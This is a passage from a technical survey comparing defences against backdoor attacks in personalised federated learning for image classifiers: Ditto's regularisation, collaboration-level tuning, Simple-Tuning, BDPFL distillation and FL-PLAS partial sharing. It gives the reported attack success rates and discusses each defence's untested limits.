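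## Which defences use personalisation itself, and how well do they work?

Four proposed defences use personalisation itself. A client can tie its model less closely to the global one, retrain its final layer after federated learning ends, learn from the global model's behaviour instead of its parameters, or keep its final layers private throughout. The last three lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of ordinary backdoors, in some tests to below 5%. Only the retraining method, Simple-Tuning, appears to have a published test against the Bad-PFL attack, in which the ASR stayed at 89%.

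### Choosing how closely to follow the global model

Li and colleagues presented Ditto as robust without any filter at the server. A global model learns from every client's data, but attackers can corrupt it. A model that a client trains only on its own data is safe from them but has few examples to learn from. An intermediate regularisation strength λ should give the client some of both advantages.

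They measured robustness as the average accuracy of benign clients on ordinary test data after an attack, and tried three attacks. In label poisoning, compromised clients train on wrong labels. In the random-update attack, they send random numbers. The third attack was model replacement. Across all datasets and attacks, Ditto was about six points more accurate than the strongest robust aggregation method. These are some of the results:

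| Dataset | Attack | Compromised clients | Global model, accuracy (%) | Local training only, accuracy (%) | Ditto, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | None | – | 91.1 | 87.6 | 94.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Label poisoning | 50% | 85.5 | 87.6 | 93.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Model replacement | 50% | 27.5 | 87.6 | 87.3 |
| FEMNIST | None | – | 80.4 | 62.8 | 83.4 |
| FEMNIST | Label poisoning | 50% | 72.7 | 62.7 | 76.2 |
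| FEMNIST | Model replacement | 20% | 31.4 | 62.0 | 61.3 |

Ditto beat both alternatives except under the heaviest model replacement, where it did about as well as training alone. Robust aggregation could improve Ditto's accuracy further. With 10% of FEMNIST clients compromised, clipping the updates at the server raised its accuracy under model replacement from 69.5% to 81.3%.

None of these tests involved a trigger. Attackers also use model replacement to plant backdoors, but Li and colleagues measured only its effect on clean accuracy. It cut the global model's accuracy to 27.5%, a drop that would be easy to notice.

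Their theory has the same limit. Suppose each of K clients wants to estimate a number of its own from n noisy measurements, where the noise has variance σ². The clients' true numbers vary around a common centre with variance τ². Kₐ of the clients are malicious, and their numbers scatter more widely around the same centre, with variance τₐ². The best λ for a benign client is then

λ* = (σ²/n) · K / [Kτ² + (Kₐ/(K − 1)) · (τₐ² − τ²)]

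With no attackers, λ* reduces to σ²/(nτ²). A client should therefore follow the global model closely when its own data are noisy or scarce, and loosely when clients differ a lot. Attackers lower λ* further. Li and colleagues prove that no other federated method is more accurate on this problem than Ditto with λ*, although a client would have to know τ to compute λ*.

Attackers have little effect on λ* in the formula, because errors in random directions mostly cancel in the average. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and their numbers scatter ten times as widely as those of honest clients (τₐ = 10τ), λ* falls by only 9%. But clients that plant a backdoor all push in the same direction. If the ten attackers each moved their number by 10τ the same way, λ* would fall by about half, by a similar calculation.

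Even a corrected formula would minimise the error on ordinary data, and a well-made backdoor adds almost nothing to that error. The practical version used in the experiments has the same problem, because a client with enough validation data picked the λ that gave the best accuracy on it. The options were 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 if the client judged the attack to be strong, and 0.1, 1 and 2 otherwise. A backdoored model has normal accuracy, so its client would choose from the higher values. In the worked example with h = 0.01, λ = 1 gives the client 99% of the backdoor, and even λ = 0.05 gives it 83%.

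### How far to collaborate with clients that may be hostile

Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, derived a similar trade-off for a different kind of personalisation. Their clients have no distance penalty. Each one instead minimises a mixture of two losses:

(1 − c) · (its own loss) + c · (the average loss of the honest clients)

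The collaboration level c runs from 0 (training alone) to 1 (full collaboration). (It is denoted λ in the paper, but it is not the regularisation strength.) A client cannot tell which of the others are honest, so it sends its current model to all of them, asks each for a gradient, and combines the gradients with a robust rule such as the trimmed mean.

More collaboration means more data and less overfitting. It also draws the client toward data unlike its own, and it lets in whatever error the robust rule fails to remove. In their bound on the client's loss, this last error grows with c², so halving the collaboration level cuts it to a quarter. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the best level is

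c* ≈ (√(d/m) − Φ) / ((f/n) · G²), limited to values between 0 and 1

Here d measures the model's complexity, m is the number of examples the client holds, and Φ is the difference between the client's data and the average across honest clients. The share of adversarial clients is f/n, and G² measures how much honest clients' gradients differ. If Φ is larger than √(d/m), the client should train alone, however few adversaries there are. Otherwise, it should collaborate less as the share of adversaries grows or as honest clients become less alike.

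They also worked out the simpler case of estimating an average and simulated it with 600 clients. For one set of values from that simulation, their formula gives a best collaboration level of 0.74 with no adversaries, 0.59 with 100 and 0.49 with 150. With 150 adversaries, choosing the right level halved the error compared with a client working alone. In classification tests with 20 clients, on phishing detection and handwritten digits, an intermediate level worked best when there were three or six adversaries and clients had little data. With nine adversaries, full collaboration gave less than 50% accuracy despite the robust rule.

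These experiments tested only sign flipping, in which adversaries reverse the direction of what they send. The theory allows adversaries to send anything, including updates that plant a backdoor, but it bounds only the loss on the client's ordinary data. A model can have a low loss on that data and still respond to every trigger. The proof also assumes bowl-shaped losses, and Allouah and colleagues leave regularisation methods like Ditto to future work. Their algorithm would also scale poorly, because each client in effect runs its own federated training with all the others.

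Both analyses explain when a client should rely less on other clients, but they optimise for clean accuracy, so neither can be used to choose a λ that stops a backdoor. In the only direct test, Qin and colleagues found that cutting Ditto's λ by a factor of ten barely lowered the ASR.

### Resetting the classifier

Qin and colleagues proposed Simple-Tuning, a defence that does not change λ. After federated learning has finished, each client resets the final layer of its model, the classifier, to random values. It then retrains that layer on its own data for ten passes, keeping every other layer frozen. The idea comes from FedRep's private classifiers.

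They tested it on CIFAR-10 against the BadNet patch and the faint Blended picture. These are the results for Ditto, next to those for retraining without a reset:

| Network | Trigger | ASR before (%) | ASR, retrained without reset (%) | ASR, Simple-Tuning (%) | Clean accuracy, before and after Simple-Tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | BadNet | 85.1 | 86.2 | 38.9 | 76.5, 80.8 |
| ResNet-18 | Blended | 95.6 | 95.7 | 47.1 | 76.6, 81.2 |
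| ConvNet | BadNet | 71.2 | 72.6 | 5.6 | 77.9, 76.7 |
| ConvNet | Blended | 76.8 | 77.1 | 17.4 | 77.8, 76.8 |

Results for federated averaging were similar. Across all eight cases, the average fall was 56.6 points, while clean accuracy rose in six and dropped by about one point in the other two.

The arithmetic of the final layer suggests why the reset is necessary. This layer scores each class by a weighted sum of features. When the client trains on an image x, the weight from feature j to class c changes in proportion to

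(p_c − y_c) · φⱼ(x)

where p_c is the predicted probability of the class, y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, and φⱼ(x) is the strength of the feature in that image. A feature that responds to the trigger is close to zero in clean images. The product is then close to zero as well, and the weight that links the trigger to the target class hardly moves, however long the client trains. Resetting the layer deletes the link, and clean images give the new classifier no reason to rebuild it.

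The new random weights on that feature hardly change either. A triggered image may therefore still be misclassified, and the wrong class would differ from client to client. The ASR counts only predictions of the attacker's target class, so it would miss these errors. Accuracy on triggered images would reveal them, but Qin and colleagues do not report it.

On ResNet-18, the Blended trigger still worked on almost half the images after the reset. Under FedRep, the same trigger worked on fewer than 20%, although FedRep's clients also have classifiers trained on clean data. The difference may come from the extractor. Under Ditto and federated averaging, the extractor trained for 1,000 rounds with a classifier that assigned triggered images to the target class, which could have moved the features of triggered images closer to those of real target images. A new classifier would then make some of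 the same mistakes. FedRep's extractor trained mostly with classifiers that had not learned to link the trigger to the target class.

Fan and colleagues tested Simple-Tuning again in 2025, on FedRep, with a wider set of attacks:

| Attack | Kind of trigger | ASR after Simple-Tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LF-Attack | Fixed | 12.59 |
| Neurotoxin | Fixed | 19.80 |
| BapFL | Planted entirely in the extractor | 22.79 |
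| PFedBA | Optimised, the same for all images | 42.36 |
| IBA | Optimised for each image | 49.31 |
| Perdoor | Optimised for each image | 63.15 |
| Bad-PFL | Natural features of the target class | 88.82 |

FedRep is an odd choice for this test because its clients never share their classifiers, so a reset has little to delete. Before the reset, ASR was only 28.4% for Neurotoxin and 98.0% for Bad-PFL. The ordering still makes sense, because a new classifier helps little against triggers whose features resemble those of the target class.

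BapFL's ASR of 22.8% is harder to explain, because Ye and colleagues found that the attack still had an ASR of 88.7% after the same defence. They used handwritten digits, on which BapFL was much stronger than on CIFAR-10, and Fan and colleagues do not report its ASR before the reset. Neither Qin and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues tested Simple-Tuning on Ditto against PFedBA or Bad-PFL, the combination that matters most for a client that trains with a regularisation term.

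### Matching behaviour instead of parameters

While Simple-Tuning cleans the client's model after the backdoor has reached it, *BDPFL* (2025) changes how knowledge reaches the client. Each client trains two models, as in Ditto. It starts one from the global model in each round and sends it back to the server, and it keeps the other private.

Mutual distillation takes the place of Ditto's distance penalty. Both models see the same local images, and each has a penalty for giving different class probabilities from the other. Earlier research had found that a backdoor can pass from one model to another through distillation, so the method adds a comparison of the models' inner layers, with a smaller weight for deeper ones:

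β_l = 1 / (1 + γl)

With γ = 1, the first layer has a weight of 0.5, the fourth 0.2 and the ninth 0.1. The weights fall with depth on the reasoning that shallow layers learn general features, while a trigger is more likely to pass through deep ones.

The last step replaces the raw outputs of each layer with an explanation heatmap, which shows the image regions that most influenced the model's choice of class. To make one, the client computes how strongly the score of a class depends on each feature map in a layer, adds up the maps using those weights, and sets negative values to zero. It then trains both models to produce similar heatmaps. This is meant to teach a model with a backdoor, which may rely on the trigger and neglect other parts of the image, to rely on the object itself.

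Distillation should transfer less of a backdoor than Ditto's distance penalty because it compares the global and personalised models only on the client's own images, none of which has a trigger. A backdoored model behaves normally on such images, so the personalised model has little of the backdoor to copy.

The experiments used 100 clients, ten per round, and α = 0.5. Three of the ten were malicious in every round, about three times the share in most of the studies described earlier. The next table gives the range over three ordinary attacks (Neurotoxin, a split trigger, and constrain-and-scale, which enlarges the poisoned update):

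| Dataset | No defence, ASR (%) | Multi-Krum, ASR (%) | BDPFL, ASR (%) | No defence, clean accuracy (%) | BDPFL, clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 53.2–76.2 | 5.1–6.1 | 2.2–4.6 | 89.2–93.0 | 90.3–93.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 58.5–79.5 | 5.2–7.2 | 1.5–3.0 | 90.4–91.2 | 90.8–91.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 55.9–81.6 | 5.9–8.9 | 1.6–2.5 | 72.9–80.9 | 80.7–81.5 |

BDPFL had the lowest ASR in every test and the least trouble with accuracy, but it beat Multi-Krum by only a few points. Multi-Krum did much worse on Ditto in the 2024 experiments by Lyu and colleagues, where ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10 kept ASRs of 20 to 62%. The attacks in the BDPFL tests may therefore have been easier to filter.

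BDPFL's results against attacks designed for personalised learning are more striking. PFedBA's attack success rate (ASR) fell from 98.7% to 3.7% on MNIST, from 97.4% to 1.2% on Fashion-MNIST and from 100% to 6.2% on CIFAR-10. BapFL's ASR fell to about 2% or less on all three datasets. The BDPFL paper does not test Bad-PFL. In a separate comparison using four other triggers, ASRs were 19 to 55% with the defence by Qin and colleagues and 1 to 4% with BDPFL.

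The paper does not specify whether its PFedBA figures are for the private models or the global one. Its aim of preserving the global model's accuracy suggests the global model, but its stated purpose of protecting personalised models suggests the private ones. If the figures are for private models, an ASR of 1 to 6% would indicate that PFedBA's optimised trigger needs a planted backdoor, and that blocking the route through the parameters is enough to stop it.

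The paper also describes two versions of the method. In the text, the smaller weights for deep layers apply when the private model learns from the global one. In the loss function and the algorithm, they apply to the model the client uploads, and the private model matches the heatmaps of all layers at full weight. Only the first version would protect the private model as intended.

The paper attributes the method's success against PFedBA to differences that the attack leaves in the heatmaps. A benign client never computes a heatmap for a triggered image, so those differences would have to appear on clean images too. The ablation suggests that heatmaps are not the main cause. With the split trigger on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 81.6% without a defence, 14.7% when the method compared raw layer outputs, and 2.5% with heatmaps. Heatmaps also raised clean accuracy from 71.1% to 80.7%.

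The BDPFL paper lacks two comparisons that would help show what distillation contributes. One is a test of Ditto under the same attacks, since Ditto has the same two models but uses a distance penalty instead of distillation. The other is a client that trains alone, whose ASR would be near its minimum even without a defence. BDPFL's advantage over training alone must therefore be in accuracy, but the paper does not measure the difference.

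The method would probably help less against Bad-PFL, because distillation on clean images would not remove features that a client's model learns from those same images.

### Keeping the final layers at home

*FL-PLAS* (2025) uses partial sharing purely as a defence. Like FedPer and FedRep, it shares the feature extractor and leaves each client its own classifier, but it is designed more for federations where most clients are malicious than for accuracy on skewed data. A private classifier doesn't need the honest majority that filters like Krum and FLAME depend on.

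The paper bases the design on an experiment with two models trained on MNIST, one clean and one backdoored. The experiment split each model into an extractor and a classifier, then recombined the halves. The trigger worked every time with the backdoored classifier, even on the clean extractor, but 10% of the time with the clean classifier on either extractor. The paper reports the same pattern for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

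The main tests used 100 clients, 30 per round and a skewed split (α = 0.2). Malicious clients poisoned 30% of their data. With 90% of clients malicious, the average results over the benign clients' models were:

| Dataset | Backdoor | Plain average, ASR (%) | FLTrust, ASR (%) | FL-PLAS, ASR (%) | Plain average, clean accuracy (%) | FL-PLAS, clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fixed patch | 100 | 10 | 10 | 97 | 94 |
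| CIFAR-10 | Fixed patch | 35 | 11 | 5 | 65 | 76 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fixed patch | 49 | 1 | 1 | 34 | 47 |
| CIFAR-10 | Green cars labelled as birds | 46 | 1 | 0.4 | 76 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Unusual aircraft labelled as trucks | 84 | 85 | 47 | 69 | 75 |

Only FLTrust came close, and it needs clean data at the server. Accuracy probably holds up because malicious clients still train mostly on ordinary images, so their feature extractors are useful to other clients. CIFAR-10 is a weak test, however, because the patch reached only 35% success under plain averaging even with nine in ten clients planting it.

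The unusual aircraft still fooled benign clients' models 47% of the time. This backdoor uses rare but real images instead of a patch. An extractor shaped mainly by malicious clients may give these images features like those of trucks, and a benign classifier that has learned from ordinary trucks will then classify them as trucks, as the attacker intended. BapFL deliberately exploits the same weakness, but the paper does not test BapFL, PFedBA or Bad-PFL. The swapping experiment cannot rule out such attacks, because its backdoor came from ordinary training and was not designed to fit inside the extractor.

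How well the defence works also depends on how many layers are shared. On CIFAR-10 with 90% malicious clients, sharing 12 layers instead of 11 raised the ASR from 10.9 to 36.9% and accuracy only from 78.1 to 78.5%. The paper concludes that sharing more layers weakens the defence, but the next row of its results, for layer 13, has an ASR of zero, which it does not explain. Small networks offer fewer good ways to divide layers into shared and private. LeNet has four layers, and keeping two of them private lowered accuracy on MNIST.

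### Assumptions, costs and tests

The table compares the proposals. Allouah and colleagues' collaboration level has its own row because it does not use a distance penalty.

| Defence | Main assumption | Cost | Attacks in published tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing λ in Ditto | An attack lowers accuracy on the client's clean validation data | A second model on each client; less help from others when λ is low | Label poisoning, random updates and model replacement, scored by accuracy; Blended at two values of λ, with little effect |
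| Choosing the collaboration level | Fewer than half of clients are adversarial, and the client can estimate how different its data are | Each client exchanges models and gradients with all others | Sign flipping only; no backdoors |
| Simple-Tuning | The backdoor depends on the classifier, and the client has enough clean data to retrain it | Ten passes over local data for one layer | BadNet and Blended on Ditto; seven attacks on FedRep, including PFedBA (42% left) and Bad-PFL (89% left) |
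| BDPFL | Models with a backdoor behave normally on the client's clean images, or differ there in ways that heatmaps can correct | Two models and heatmaps for many layers in every training step | Ordinary attacks, BapFL and PFedBA (1 to 6% left); not Bad-PFL |
| FL-PLAS | The backdoor cannot work without a poisoned classifier | No extra computation; some accuracy on small networks | Fixed patches, mislabelled green cars and unusual aircraft (47% left), with up to 90% of clients malicious; not BapFL, PFedBA or Bad-PFL |
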